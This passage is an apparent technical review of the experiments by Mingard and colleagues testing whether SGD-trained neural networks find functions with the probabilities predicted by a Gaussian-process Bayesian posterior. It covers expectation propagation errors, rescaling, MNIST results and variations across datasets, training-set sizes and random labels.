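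Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that the MSE method is not fully Bayesian, because it treats the training labels as noisy numbers and the test labels as thresholded outputs, but they believe the differences are small. This seems plausible for easy images, because with 10,000 training examples both posteriors probably assign the label a probability close to 1. The difference could be larger for hard images. If five independent images each had the probabilities from this example, the string with all five labels positive would be 1.9 times as probable under MSE as under the 0-1 likelihood. This factor would be too small to see on a plot covering many orders of magnitude, but it is as large as some of the second-order effects that researchers might want to attribute to the optimiser.

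### Expectation propagation

For networks trained with cross-entropy loss, Mingard and colleagues return to the 0-1 likelihood, which they think best describes an optimiser that stops at the first perfect fit. P(S) is then the probability that 10,000 correlated outputs all have the right signs. The arcsine formula gives this probability for two outputs, but there is no practical formula for 10,000.

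They use expectation propagation (EP), which replaces the hard requirement that each output have the right sign with a soft one in the shape of a bell curve. Bell curves are convenient because multiplying them together gives another bell curve, whose total can be calculated exactly. The algorithm adjusts them one at a time:

1. Remove the bell curve for one training example from the current approximation.
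2. Put the true requirement for that example in its place. With only one hard requirement, the total probability, mean and variance have exact formulas.
3. Choose a new bell curve for the example that reproduces these values.
4. Go on to the next example, and keep cycling through the training set until nothing changes.

The total probability under the final approximation is the estimate of P(S). Applying the same procedure to the labels on S and E together gives P(f), and dividing P(f) by P(S) gives the posterior.

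This ratio can be used to estimate the probability of any string, including strings far too rare to turn up in a sample. For example, Mingard and colleagues took the correct string for E, flipped 40 randomly chosen labels and estimated the probability of the result. They did this for 10 or 20 random strings at each number of errors, from 0 to all 100 labels. If they multiplied the average probability at each number of errors by the number of such strings and added up the results, the total should be 1, but they got about 0.1. They call this encouraging, since their random strings may have missed some of the more probable ones. Still, it shows that the absolute values are uncertain by perhaps a factor of ten, even on this fairly easy task.

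### How far EP can be wrong

Cunningham, Hennig and Lacoste-Julien (2011), in *Gaussian Probabilities and Expectation Propagation*, tested EP on problems of this type, with up to 100 variables. When each requirement concerned a single variable, as it does here, the error in the logarithm of the probability was typically around 0.01% and rarely above 1%. EP is exact when the variables are independent and becomes less accurate as they become more correlated.

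They also constructed cases in which EP fails badly. Repeating the same requirement 1,000 times doesn't change the true probability, but it made EP's estimate far too low. In other cases, each requirement taken alone allowed outcomes that another requirement excluded, and EP's estimate was too high. Running the algorithm for longer doesn't help, because it converges quickly even when its estimate is wrong.

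A training set of handwritten digits may resemble the case with repeated requirements. If a network labels 900 similar 7s correctly, it will probably label the next one correctly too, so the requirement for that image adds little. Cunningham and colleagues mention earlier work in which repeating data points made EP's estimates much worse. Near-duplicates among the training images could therefore make P(S) and P(f) come out too low, although nobody has shown that this is the main cause of error in the digit experiments.

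Studies of ordinary classification problems are more favourable to EP. Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximations for Gaussian Process Classification*, compared EP with a slow but careful sampling method and found it "surprisingly accurate". Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008), in *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, concluded that EP is almost always the best choice unless computing time is very short. They also found that some approximations predict labels well but estimate P(S) poorly, so good predictions alone don't show that an approximation will estimate a ratio of such probabilities accurately.

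The accuracy figures also need careful reading because they describe errors in the logarithm of the probability. If P(S) is 10^-300, a 1% error in its logarithm changes P(S) by a factor of 1,000. Valle Pérez and colleagues report that EP and a simpler approximation, Laplace's method, differed by less than about 10% in the logarithm on sets of 1,000 images. At 10^-300, a 10% difference in the logarithm would change P(S) by a factor of 10^30.

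Much of this error should cancel in the posterior, because P(f) and P(S) share the same 10,000 training labels and P(f) adds only the 100 labels on E. An error in P(S) also multiplies all the posterior probabilities by the same factor, so it does not change their ratios. This fits the conclusion of Mingard and colleagues that EP estimates relative probabilities reasonably well and absolute ones less well.

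They argue that EP's estimates are generally too low and cite the 2018 paper in support, but in its discussion of the seven-input network, that paper says EP "appears to overestimate probabilities". Cunningham and colleagues showed that EP can err in either direction, so the direction may differ between problems.

On handwritten digits, the evidence that EP underestimates probabilities comes from comparing its posterior with the exact MSE posterior. The two were correlated, but the EP values were systematically lower. When Mingard and colleagues compared networks trained with MSE and with CE, the probabilities scattered evenly around equality, so they concluded that EP caused most of the gap. Some of the gap could be real, though, because the two posteriors use different likelihoods. In the example with two points, the exact probability of the more probable label was 0.795 under the 0-1 likelihood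 and 0.908 under MSE. Better evidence comes from a small network that they could sample directly, where the EP values were far too low for the more complicated functions.

### What rescaling can repair

Training frequencies add up to 1 automatically, but EP's estimates for the functions found by training usually add up to less. Mingard and colleagues multiply them all by a constant that makes the total 1. They applied this correction to all their EP results unless they stated otherwise. The constants varied enormously:

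| Network and data | Multiplied by | Total before rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 3.59 | 0.28 |
| Fully connected, ionosphere | 97 | 0.010 |
| LSTM, film reviews | 1.15 × 10^5 | 0.0000087 |

The ionosphere data are radar measurements with 34 features each. An LSTM is a network that reads a text one word at a time. For the digits, Mingard and colleagues calculated the constant from the experiment with the highest total, which used Adam with batches of 128, and applied it to the other experiments with the same network.

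Rescaling can correct an error in EP's estimate of P(S), because that error multiplies every function's probability by the same amount, but it can't correct errors that vary from function to function. EP also seems to compress differences between probabilities, so points that should lie on a line of slope 1 on a logarithmic plot lie on a shallower one. If EP raised every true probability to the power 0.8, for example, a function 100 times as probable as another would appear only about 40 times as probable, and rescaling couldn't correct this.

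After rescaling, the overall level of the EP estimates is not evidence of agreement, because the rescaling forces the two totals to be equal. This matters little for the digits, where a factor of 3.59 is small compared with the range of probabilities on the plot. It matters more for the LSTM. Its CE experiment had 10,000 training runs, so the functions with reliable counts span at most three orders of magnitude, while the correction is five orders of magnitude. Agreement in that plot can only mean that training tends to produce more often the functions that are more probable under EP. Mingard and colleagues recognised the problem and ran smaller MSE experiments on the LSTM, in which the two methods gave probabilities of the same order of magnitude without rescaling.

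Setting the total to 1 is also less justified for the LSTM and the ionosphere data. Mingard and colleagues intended the correction for cases where MSE sampling shows that the functions found by training hold nearly all of the posterior probability. In the MSE experiments, the functions that both methods found held only 54% of the posterior probability for the LSTM and 43% for the ionosphere data. If the same were true for CE, setting the total to 1 would overstate the posterior probabilities by a factor of about two. That error would be small compared with the corrections of 100,000 and 97, but it is another reason not to rely much on the absolute values.

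For the LSTM posterior, Mingard and colleagues also replaced the 0-1 likelihood, which made EP numerically unstable, with a smoother version in which an output near zero is compatible with either label. They tested the effect of this smoothing on 100 random strings for the fully connected digit network. It changed the log probability by 0.013% on average and by 0.58% at most.

### Remaining mismatches

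The trained networks start with all biases at zero, while the Gaussian process gives the initial biases a small spread, typically a tenth of σ_w. *A Framework and Benchmark for Deep Batch Active Learning for Regression* (2022) gives a kernel for networks whose biases start at zero, which omits the σ_b² terms. This kernel would have matched the initialisation of the fully connected networks more closely.

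The extra bias matters less when the inputs are larger. If σ_w is 1 and σ_b is 0.1, the biases add 0.01 to every value of K⁰. For two images that share no bright pixels and have an average squared pixel value of 0.1, this raises the initial correlation from 0 to about 0.09. Mingard and colleagues typically used pixel values between 0 and 1 for MSE but between 0 and 255 for CE. The larger scale multiplies the image part of K⁰ by about 65,000, so the same bias would make almost no difference in the CE experiments. Training also moves the biases away from zero, so a prior without them might not predict the trained networks better.

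The spread of the weights can matter more. When Valle Pérez and colleagues compared training with the posterior for their seven-input network, they found close agreement with σ_w and σ_b both set to 10, but a significantly worse correlation with both set to 1. This seems to conflict with their finding that the prior hardly depends on the distribution of the parameters, although EP's errors may have contributed to the difference. If researchers could choose these values freely, they could pick the ones that made the posterior look most like training. Mingard and colleagues limited this choice by taking σ_w from the initialisation of the trained network. For one image classifier, however, the Gaussian process lacked the trained network's batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network during training.

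A more serious limitation is that all the CE comparisons that score a list of functions by the ratio P(f)/P(S) include only functions that the optimiser found. If the posterior favours a function that training never reaches, it does not appear on the plot.

Suppose the posterior gives 40% to function A, 10% to B and 50% to C, while training finds A 80% of the time, B 20% of the time and C never. Scoring only A and B gives 0.4 and 0.1, which rescaling doubles to 0.8 and 0.2. These match the training frequencies exactly, even though training missed half of the posterior probability. Mingard and colleagues argue that the correlation would be poor if many other functions had high posterior probability, but it is not poor in this example.

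The MSE method avoids this problem because it samples the posterior independently of the training runs. Function C would appear in half of the posterior samples and in none of the trained networks, so the plot would show it on an axis. For the fully connected network on handwritten digits, Mingard and colleagues took a million posterior samples and trained a million networks.

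## What did the main experiment on handwritten digits find?

A million training runs and a million posterior samples produced mostly the same functions, with broadly similar probabilities. Mingard and colleagues trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units on 10,000 MNIST images, then compared functions on 100 held-out images. They used plain SGD with MSE loss, which avoids errors from expectation propagation (EP) in the comparison.

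### Which functions turned up, and how often

| | SGD | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Average error on the 100 images | 1.88% | 1.61% |
| Probability on the 913 functions that both found | 97.70% | 99.96% |
| Probability on functions that only this method found | 2.30% | 0.04% |

There are about 10^30 possible functions, or ways to label the held-out images, but the same few tens of them account for 90% of the probability under each method. Mingard (2025) reports in his doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, that one function, which makes a single error, accounts for about half of the probability under both. The two probabilities for a shared function typically differ by less than a factor of ten.

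SGD found every function that had a high probability under the posterior. The functions it missed account for only about 400 of the million posterior samples. By contrast, about 23,000 training runs ended in functions that never appeared among the posterior samples.

This imbalance is too large to be due to chance. If both samples had come from the same distribution, about the same share of each would consist of functions that the other missed. SGD therefore spreads more of its probability over rare functions than the posterior does. Rare functions tend to have more errors, which fits with SGD's slightly higher average error. Some of the extra variety could come from stopping training at the first perfect fit, before the outputs are as close to their targets as the MSE posterior assumes, rather than from SGD itself.

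### How to read the scatter plot

Mingard and colleagues show the comparison in a scatter plot where each dot is one function. A dot's horizontal position is the fraction of training runs that ended in that function, and its vertical position is the function's fraction of the posterior samples. Both axes are logarithmic, and a dashed diagonal marks equal probability. Dots below the diagonal are functions that SGD finds more often than the posterior predicts. A dot's colour shows the function's number of errors. A dotted vertical line separates the most common functions, which together account for just over 90% of SGD's probability, from the rest.

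Suppose 50,000 training runs and 20,000 posterior samples give the same function. Its probability is then 5% under SGD and 2% under the posterior, so its dot lies 0.4 orders of magnitude below the diagonal. On axes that cover about five orders of magnitude, this looks like a near match, even though SGD finds the function 2.5 times as often.

If a function turned up in only one of the samples, Mingard and colleagues put its dot on the edge of the plot, because it has no measured probability under the other method and a logarithmic axis cannot show zero. For example, a function that SGD found but the posterior sample did not contain lies on the horizontal axis, at its SGD probability. Functions that turned up fewer than 10 times also go on the edges.

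The farther along the axis a dot lies, the more serious the disagreement might be. If a function never appears in a million posterior samples, its posterior probability is probably below three in a million. A function that SGD found 12 times might be only four times as probable under SGD as under the posterior, but one that SGD found 5,000 times would be more than 1,000 times as probable, and the posterior would not account for something important about training.

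The dots are near the diagonal for common functions but farther from it for rare ones. Mingard notes that where SGD's probability is low, all the functions lie below the diagonal, and concludes that the two distributions "could not be equal". The table shows the same imbalance.

The 2020 paper emphasises that a factor of ten is tiny compared with the differences in probability between functions. The average posterior probability of all the labelings is 2^-100, or about 10^-30, so even a function with a probability of one in 100,000 is about 10^25 times as probable as the average.

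### Errors image by image

Only a few functions dominate because most of the 100 images are easy to classify. Mingard and colleagues calculated p_i, the probability that image i gets the wrong label, and found that it varies by many orders of magnitude between images. Most of the errors occur on a few hard images.

They also tested whether errors on different images are independent. If they are, the probability of a whole labeling is a product with one factor for each image:

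P(f|S) ≈ ∏ p_i (over the images that f gets wrong) × ∏ (1 − p_i) (over the images that f gets right)

For the functions common enough to measure, this product was close to the observed frequency under both SGD and the Gaussian process. It would have been inaccurate if errors on different images had been correlated, for example if two ambiguous 9s had been misclassified together in some runs and classified correctly together in others.

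In a simplified case, only three images are ever mislabelled, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The labeling in which only the first is wrong has a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 38%. The perfect labeling has a probability of 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 25%, so the most common function has one error. The real experiment has the same pattern. If its errors are independent, exactly one image gets the wrong label more often than the right one.

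Independence also affects how much evidence the 913 shared functions provide. In the simplified case, three error rates determine the probabilities of all eight possible labelings. With ten hard images, ten error rates would determine the probabilities of 1,024 labelings. If SGD and the posterior mislabel each of the hardest images about equally often, and errors on different images are independent, the two methods must also produce whole labelings with similar probabilities. Mingard and colleagues found that the error rates under the two methods agree fairly closely for the hardest images, and they say this helps explain the agreement between functions. So although the plot contains hundreds of dots, the number of separate facts about training that it confirms is probably closer to the number of hard images.

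### Scoring labelings with up to 100 errors

Sampling only reveals functions that are probable enough to turn up, and these have few errors. For independent errors with an average of μ, Mingard and colleagues cite an upper limit on the probability of k or more errors:

exp(−k(ln(k/μ) − 1) − μ)

Because the Gaussian process averages 1.61 errors, the probability that a sampled function makes 10 or more is at most about one in 19,000. For 50 or more, it is below 10^-53, so no feasible number of samples would include such a function.

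The second experiment therefore constructs bad functions directly. For each number of errors, Mingard and colleagues used EP to score 20 randomly corrupted copies of the correct labeling. This experiment involves no training runs, so its results describe only the posterior.

The average logarithm of the probability fell almost linearly as the number of errors rose, so each additional error divided the probability by roughly the same factor. *Neural networks are fundamentally (almost) Bayesian* reports that the probabilities varied over 200 orders of magnitude.

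A bias this steep is necessary because bad labelings are so much more numerous than good ones:

| Errors | Number of labelings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 4,950 |
| 3 | 161,700 |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10^13 |
| 50 | 1.0 × 10^29 |

More than half of all labelings have between 47 and 53 errors, and only about 10^-23 percent have three or fewer. Even if each labeling with three or fewer errors were a million times as probable as each of the others, the group would account for almost none of the total probability. To account for half, its labelings would have to be about 8 × 10^24 times as probable as the others.

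One can also work out how steep the decline has to be. Suppose that each additional error makes a labeling q times less probable. All the labelings with k errors together then have a weight proportional to

C(100, k) / q^k

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 100. The average number of errors is 100/(1 + q). If each error merely halved the probability, a typical sample would get 33 images wrong. If each error divided it by 10, the average would be about 9. To bring the average down to 1.61, each error has to make a labeling about 61 times less probable, and a labeling that gets everything wrong is then less probable than the perfect one by about 179 orders of magnitude. This is a simplification, since the real images differ in difficulty, but it comes out close to the range that the experiment found.

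In a separate test, Mingard and colleagues confirmed that the same kind of network can express functions with any number of errors on both the training and held-out images, so an inability to produce the bad labelings doesn't explain why they are improbable.

Independence probably explains the straight line too, as Mingard and colleagues point out. If images are mislabelled independently, each additional error multiplies the probability by another small factor. Any accurate classifier with independent errors would show something similar, so the straight line is not distinctive of neural networks. We still need to explain why the untrained network, once restricted to functions that fit 10,000 examples, makes errors on new images so improbable.

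### How far to trust the scan

The probabilities in this experiment are less reliable than those in the first because their estimated total is about 0.1 instead of 1. Part of the shortfall may come from the hardest image. In the first experiment, a single labeling with one error held about half of the posterior probability. There are 100 labelings with one error, so 20 random choices have about a one-in-five chance of including that one. If they miss it, the estimated total loses about half of the probability.

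The same effect explains how the most probable function in the first experiment can have one error even though, in the second, labelings with one error are on average less probable than the perfect labeling. Most of the 100 labelings with one error mislabel an easy image, which lowers the average.

Random flips could also miss a labeling that has many errors but a high probability. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the million posterior samples as a check, since any function with a high probability should have appeared among them.

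The two experiments also use different likelihoods, MSE in the first and 0-1 in the second. Mingard and colleagues tried applying EP to the MSE posterior, but preliminary tests showed significant systematic errors. They estimate that the choice of likelihood changes the probabilities by less than a few orders of magnitude, which would hardly affect a trend that covers 200 orders of magnitude.

A bigger gap is that nobody can measure how often SGD would find functions with many errors. If the posterior gave a function a probability of 10^-60 and SGD gave it 10^-20, the two would disagree by 40 orders of magnitude, but a million training runs would not show the difference. In the plot of the second experiment, a box marking the range covered by the first takes up only a corner. Mingard and colleagues infer from the agreement inside that box that SGD must also find functions with many errors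 far less often, on average, than functions with few. They say they can "only conjecture" that SGD's probabilities follow the same exponential decline over the whole range.

This hardly matters for explaining average accuracy. SGD's average error was 1.88%, so functions with many errors cannot have had much total probability, however it was distributed among them. But the conjecture is the only basis for predicting how often training produces a particular function with many errors.

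### Are the probable functions simpler?

Mingard and colleagues also asked whether the functions with high posterior probability are simple. They measured complexity with the *critical sample ratio*, which is the fraction of images whose label from the network can change when each pixel changes by no more than a small amount r. The ratio is low for a simple function because the boundary between odd and even runs through the space between the digits, so few images lie close to it. The ratio is higher for a complicated function because its boundary winds around individual images.

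Labelings with more errors had higher ratios, and those with higher ratios had lower posterior probabilities. A labeling that gets all 100 held-out images wrong isn't simple either, because the function must still label the 10,000 training images correctly, which makes each held-out image an exception among similar images with the opposite label.

A string of 100 labels has no critical sample ratio of its own, because it doesn't determine what happens when someone changes a few pixels. Mingard and colleagues had to train a network to produce each labeling and then measure the ratio for that network, so the result partly reflects how training fits odd exceptions. They argue that SGD finds functions similar to those that random sampling would find, so the ratio should be roughly right. But their evidence for that similarity covers only common functions, and most of the labelings in this test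 are far too rare to appear in any sample. A very similar experiment in the 2018 paper by Valle Pérez and colleagues provides better support. It measured the ratio on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, without training the network, and produced much the same pattern.

### Changing the held-out images

A few hard images largely determine the result, so a different choice of images could change it. Mingard and colleagues repeated the comparison on a second, non-overlapping set of 100 randomly chosen held-out images. The average error was 2.20% on the first set and 1.62% on the second. On the second set, the perfect labeling was significantly more probable, and the most common labeling with one error was less probable. The relation between the training frequencies and the posterior looked much the same for both sets, apart from small differences in slope.

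Unlike the main experiment, this one used Adam with CE loss, so its posterior came from EP. That approximation may explain the small differences in slope.

Another experiment matched the main one more closely, using SGD, MSE loss and a million training runs, but it had only 50 held-out images. One of these was hard to classify, which raised the error rates. On the scale of the plot, SGD found every function in the posterior sample. SGD had a lower average error than the Gaussian process (2.64% against 3.22%), whereas it had done slightly worse on the 100 images in the main experiment (1.88% against 1.61%). The batch size also differed (128 instead of 32), so the change of images may not be the only reason for the reversal. Either way, the gap in the main experiment doesn't show that SGD generally does worse than the posterior.

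The training set also matters because it affects which held-out images are hard. Mingard and colleagues tried other training sets, mainly to check that their results did not depend on one particular choice. They suggest averaging over many training sets in future work.

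## Does the agreement hold for other networks, datasets and labels?

Mingard and colleagues also found a match between training and the posterior for pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar measurements, though it was usually less close than for handwritten digits. The match weakened when they cut the training set to 1,000 images, and it failed for most training runs when they randomised a fifth of the training labels. All these tests used small networks and two-class tasks, and some used far fewer training runs than the main experiment.

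The table lists the experiments that changed the network, the data, the size of the training set or the labels. Shared mass is the fraction of each method's probability that falls on functions the other method also found. A dash marks a figure that the paper doesn't give, or shared mass for CE loss, which has no meaning because the posterior was calculated only for functions that training found. The paper's experiments usually used between 10,000 and a million training runs.

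| Network and data | Training / held-out examples | Loss, optimiser | Trained networks / posterior samples | Error: trained / posterior | Shared mass: trained / posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, clothing | 10,000 / 100 | CE, Adam | – | 2.11% / – | – |
| Convolutional, clothing | 10,000 / 100 | CE, Adam | – | 2.25% / – | – |
| Convolutional with max-pooling, clothing | 10,000 / 100 | CE, Adam | – | 1.96% / – | – |
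| Convolutional with max-pooling and batch normalisation, clothing | 10,000 / 100 | CE, Adam | – | 2.11% / – | – |
| Convolutional with max-pooling, clothing | 10,000 / 100 | MSE, SGD | 2,000 / 100,000 | 2.01% / 2.00% | – |
| LSTM, film reviews | 45,000 / 50 | CE, Adam | 10,000 / – | 4.28% / – | – |
| LSTM, film reviews | 45,000 / 50 | MSE, Adadelta | 2,200 / 26,000 | 5.22% / 5.04% | 77.0% / 54.1% |
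| Fully connected, ionosphere | 301 / 50 | CE, Adam | – | 5.88% / – | – |
| Fully connected, ionosphere | 301 / 50 | MSE, Adam | – | 4.59% / 5.41% | 99.8% / 43.1% |
| Fully connected, digits | 1,000 / 100 | CE, Adam | – | 6.65% / – | – |
| Fully connected, digits | 5,000 / 100 | CE, Adam | – | 3.33% / – | – |
| Fully connected, digits | 20,000 / 100 | CE, Adam | – | 0.89% / – | – |
| Fully connected, digits | 1,000 / 100 | MSE, Adagrad | – | – | about 40% / – |
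| Fully connected, digits | 5,000 / 100 | MSE, Adagrad | – | – | – / about 100% |
| Fully connected, digits, 20% of labels random | 10,000 / 50 | MSE, SGD or Adam | 100,000 / – | 13.4% / 5.80% | 24.3% / 99.3% |

### Pictures of clothing

Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST but shows items of clothing. Mingard and colleagues put T-shirts, coats, pullovers, shirts and bags in one class, and trousers, dresses, sandals, trainers and ankle boots in the other. The network therefore doesn't have to make some hard distinctions, such as telling a shirt from a similar-looking coat, because both are in the same class.

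The experiments included a fully connected network and several convolutional ones. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, so it can detect the same pattern wherever it occurs. The convolutional networks had a single convolutional layer with 32 3-by-3-pixel filters, followed by a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. Some also had max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block of a filter's outputs and makes the network less sensitive to a pattern's exact position.

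Max-pooling lowered the average error of the trained networks from 2.25% to 1.96%. An important part of the gain came from one function that misclassifies one held-out image, which became notably more probable under both training and the posterior. This is useful evidence because someone who had computed only the Gaussian processes with and without max-pooling could have predicted that max-pooling would make training find this function more often. But this is only one function and one set of held-out images, on which the average error fell by about 0.3 images out of 100.

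Adding batch normalisation then raised the error from 1.96% to 2.11%. This increase is about half as large as the improvement from max-pooling, although Mingard and colleagues describe the effect of batch normalisation as relatively small. Their posterior could not have predicted the increase, because they used the same kernel with and without batch normalisation.

In all the CE experiments on clothing, probabilities under training and the posterior were strongly correlated but did not match closely. Mingard and colleagues suspect that the EP approximation caused the mismatch, and cite the MSE run on the convolutional network with max-pooling, where the match was better. That run is weak evidence, because more than 99% of its 2,000 trained networks produced the same function, which also accounted for more than 99% of the posterior samples. Fewer than 20 networks produced any other function,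 so at most one of those functions could have appeared the ten times that Mingard and colleagues require for a reliable count.

The run shows that both methods nearly always make the same mistakes. The average error was almost exactly 2% under each, so the dominant function must mislabel two of the 100 images. The methods are unlikely to agree by chance on one pair of images out of thousands, although two odd images might mislead almost any accurate classifier. Testing whether the posterior predicts relative probabilities requires an experiment in which several functions each turn up often, rather than one that dominates.

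### Film reviews and radar measurements

The film reviews come from IMDb, and the network classifies each one as positive or negative. Mingard and colleagues removed the most common words so that functions would recur, and doing so may also have made agreement with the posterior more likely.

With CE loss, the researchers found what they call a reasonable correlation between the LSTM's training frequencies and the posterior probabilities, but only after multiplying the EP estimates by more than 100,000. The MSE experiment avoids this problem. It used Adadelta, a variant of SGD that adapts its step sizes. On average, the trained networks misclassified about 2.6 reviews out of 50, compared with about 2.5 for the posterior.

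The shared functions held 77.0% of the training probability but only 54.1% of the posterior probability. The posterior figure would be the lower one even if the two distributions were identical, because 2,200 trained networks would miss many of the functions found in 26,000 posterior samples. For example, a function with a probability of one in 5,000 under both methods has a 99% chance of appearing among the posterior samples but only a 36% chance of appearing among the trained networks. The 54.1% figure therefore doesn't show that nearly half of the posterior probability belongs to functions that training never reaches.

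The result is therefore compatible with close agreement, but also with considerable disagreement about rare functions. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were very limited. They also compared the 10,000 networks trained with CE loss to samples from the MSE posterior. This comparison avoids EP but mixes two loss functions.

The ionosphere task is to detect whether a radar measurement shows any structure in the upper atmosphere. Mingard and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 256 units on 301 examples and held out 50. With MSE loss, functions found in both the training and posterior samples accounted for 99.8% of the training probability but only 43.1% of the posterior probability. Adam never produced the functions that made up the other 57%.

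Some of this gap may again come from the limited number of runs, and Mingard and colleagues add the qualification "for this level of sampling". The average errors are more informative here, because a small sample makes an average noisier but doesn't systematically raise or lower it. Networks trained with Adam got about 2.3 of the 50 examples wrong on average, compared with 2.7 for the posterior. This suggests Adam concentrates somewhat on the more accurate functions among those the posterior favours, although a difference of 0.4 examples could easily disappear on another held-out set. The posterior was also less biased towards functions with few errors than it was on digits or clothing.

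### The size of the training set

Mingard and colleagues compared training sets of 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 images of handwritten digits, using Adam and cross-entropy loss. The average error fell from 6.65% with 1,000 images to 0.89% with 20,000. As the training set grew, the probability of the most common function rose by several orders of magnitude under both training and the posterior, and fewer functions accounted for 90% of the probability. The correlation between the two methods became significantly tighter.

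More data should concentrate the probability in this way, because each new example rules out the functions that mislabel it. If errors were independent and equally likely on all 100 held-out images, the perfect labeling would have a probability of about 0.1% at an error rate of 6.65%, and 41% at an error rate of 0.89%. Real errors cluster on a few hard images, which makes the most common functions more probable than these estimates, but adding data has a similar effect.

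In an MSE experiment with Adagrad, another variant of SGD, the result was worst for the smallest training set, 1,000 images, where the functions in the posterior sample accounted for only about 40% of Adagrad's probability. For 5,000 and 10,000 images, Mingard and colleagues report instead that the shared functions held nearly all of the *posterior's* probability. The experiment with random labels shows that functions can hold most of the posterior's probability without holding most of the probability under training. In the main experiment, which used 10,000 images, the shared functions held 97.7% of SGD's probability, but the paper gives no such figure for 5,000 images.

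Sampling could partly explain the low overlap at 1,000 images. When the error rate is high, probability spreads over a great many rare functions, so even two samples from the same distribution would each contain many functions that the other lacked. The overlap between two separate batches of Adagrad runs would be a useful baseline, but the paper doesn't report it. If that overlap were also about 40%, there would be no sign of disagreement with the posterior, but if it were 90%, the disagreement would be large.

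A tighter correlation also doesn't have to mean that individual predictions have improved. Suppose that training probabilities scatter around the posterior's predictions with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, whatever the size of the training set. If the posterior probabilities themselves have a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude across functions, the correlation is 0.71. If more data increases that spread to one and a half orders of magnitude, the correlation rises to 0.95, although the predictions are no more accurate. Mingard and colleagues found that the probabilities of the most common functions rose by orders of magnitude, so a wider spread could account for some of the tighter correlation.

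Results from Pakman and colleagues independently support the trend, and they avoid this problem by comparing accuracy rather than function frequencies. They studied small convolutional networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, on images of digits and clothing with all ten classes. For their basic network on digits, gradient descent was 30.2 percentage points more accurate than random sampling with 30 training images, and 13.5 points more accurate with 600. The gap did not shrink with every increase in training set size for every network, and 13.5 points is still a large difference. Because these training sets were far smaller than those of Mingard and colleagues, we can't infer how much of a gap would remain at 10,000 images.

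### Random labels

Agreement was much worse when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the labels on the 10,000 training images. There were two classes, so about half of the randomised labels, or roughly 1,000, would have been wrong. The networks still had to fit every training label, including the wrong ones. The held-out set contained 50 images.

| | Trained networks | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
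| Error with correct labels | 2.64% | 3.22% |
| Error with 20% random labels | 13.4% | 5.80% |
| Shared mass with 20% random labels | 24.3% | 99.3% |

With correct labels, the trained networks did slightly better than the posterior. Random labels nearly doubled the posterior's error but multiplied the trained networks' error by five, so the networks then did much worse than the posterior.

Training found nearly all the functions with high posterior probability, and the functions it found account for 99.3% of the posterior's mass. But only 24.3% of the training runs ended in functions that appeared in the posterior sample. If a function has high posterior probability, training will probably find it in some runs, but the posterior does not predict which functions most runs will produce.

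A scatter plot of only the shared functions could hide this failure. Together, these functions are about four times as probable under the posterior as under training, but that difference of 0.6 orders of magnitude looks small on a logarithmic plot. The runs that disagree most with the posterior lie on the edge of the plot, where a reader might take them for rare exceptions.

Too few posterior samples could lower the 24.3%, but they could not explain the large difference in average error. The posterior's 5.80% error means that it mislabels about three of the 50 images on average, while the trained networks mislabel between six and seven. The networks' higher error also helps explain why so many runs produced functions that were missing from the posterior sample, because there are about 100 million ways to mislabel seven images out of 50 but only 19,600 ways to mislabel three.

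It is unclear which optimiser produced this result. The caption in the main text attributes the training probability and an error rate to SGD, but then refers to what "the Adam optimiser" finds. The appendix repeats the data and mentions only SGD, so the reference to Adam may be a mistake.

Mingard and colleagues attribute the poor agreement to a weaker bias in the posterior, which would leave more room for other influences on where training ends. Their EP calculations support the claim that the bias is weaker. The posterior probability of a labeling fell less steeply with each additional error when 20% of the labels were random than when all were correct, and less steeply still at 50%. If every error divides a labeling's probability by the same factor, as in the simplified calculation for the main experiment, that factor must be about 30 with correct labels and 16 with random ones to match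 the posterior's average errors in the table. To match the trained networks' average errors, it would have to fall from 37 to about 6.

The posterior's bias weakened, but the bias of training weakened far more. The explanation accounts for why the two could differ, but not for why training moved towards functions with more errors. Since the trained networks generalised worse than the posterior, the result also doesn't support the view that SGD supplies the useful bias. It limits how far one can use the posterior to predict training, especially since large datasets labelled by people usually contain some mistakes.

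### Settings without a test

The method works only when functions recur, which limits it to distributions that strongly favour a few functions. Mingard and colleagues expect training to follow the posterior for these same distributions. They acknowledge part of this problem when they recommend that future work study tasks with higher error rates, where they note that the optimiser's own bias may be larger.

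None of their comparisons has more than two classes. With ten classes, there are 10^100 ways to label 100 images, so networks have more ways to disagree. If trained networks gave each image its most popular label 90% of the time, independently of the other images, the most common labeling of 100 images would appear about once in 38,000 runs. For 20 images, it would appear in 12% of runs, so a comparison with a smaller held-out set would be feasible. Pakman and colleagues compared random sampling and gradient descent with ten classes, but only by accuracy.

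Regression, where a network predicts a number, needs a different comparison because two runs almost never give exactly the same output. Researchers could sort the outputs into ranges, or compare their averages, spreads and correlations. The posterior would be easier to compute than for classification, because it can be calculated exactly when outputs don't have to be turned into labels.

Modern image classifiers have dozens of layers, whereas the convolutional networks in these experiments had one convolutional layer. Theory gives some reason to expect a network's shape to matter. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network. It proves that most solutions that fit the training data generalise badly when the network is wide compared with its depth, but well when it is deep compared with its width. Gradient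 descent finds good solutions even in the wide case, so training and random sampling must favour different functions there. This is a concern for the Gaussian-process approach, which relies on wide networks, but matrix factorisation differs enough from image classification that the proof doesn't contradict the results on digits.

Researchers have not yet tested the agreement in transformers. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) finds that randomly initialised transformers tend to compute functions with low sensitivity, meaning that changing one input bit seldom changes the output. It then cites the agreement that Mingard and colleagues found in other networks, and infers that trained transformers could have the same bias. This is a reasonable hypothesis, and the paper words it cautiously, but it assumes that the agreement extends to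 transformers.

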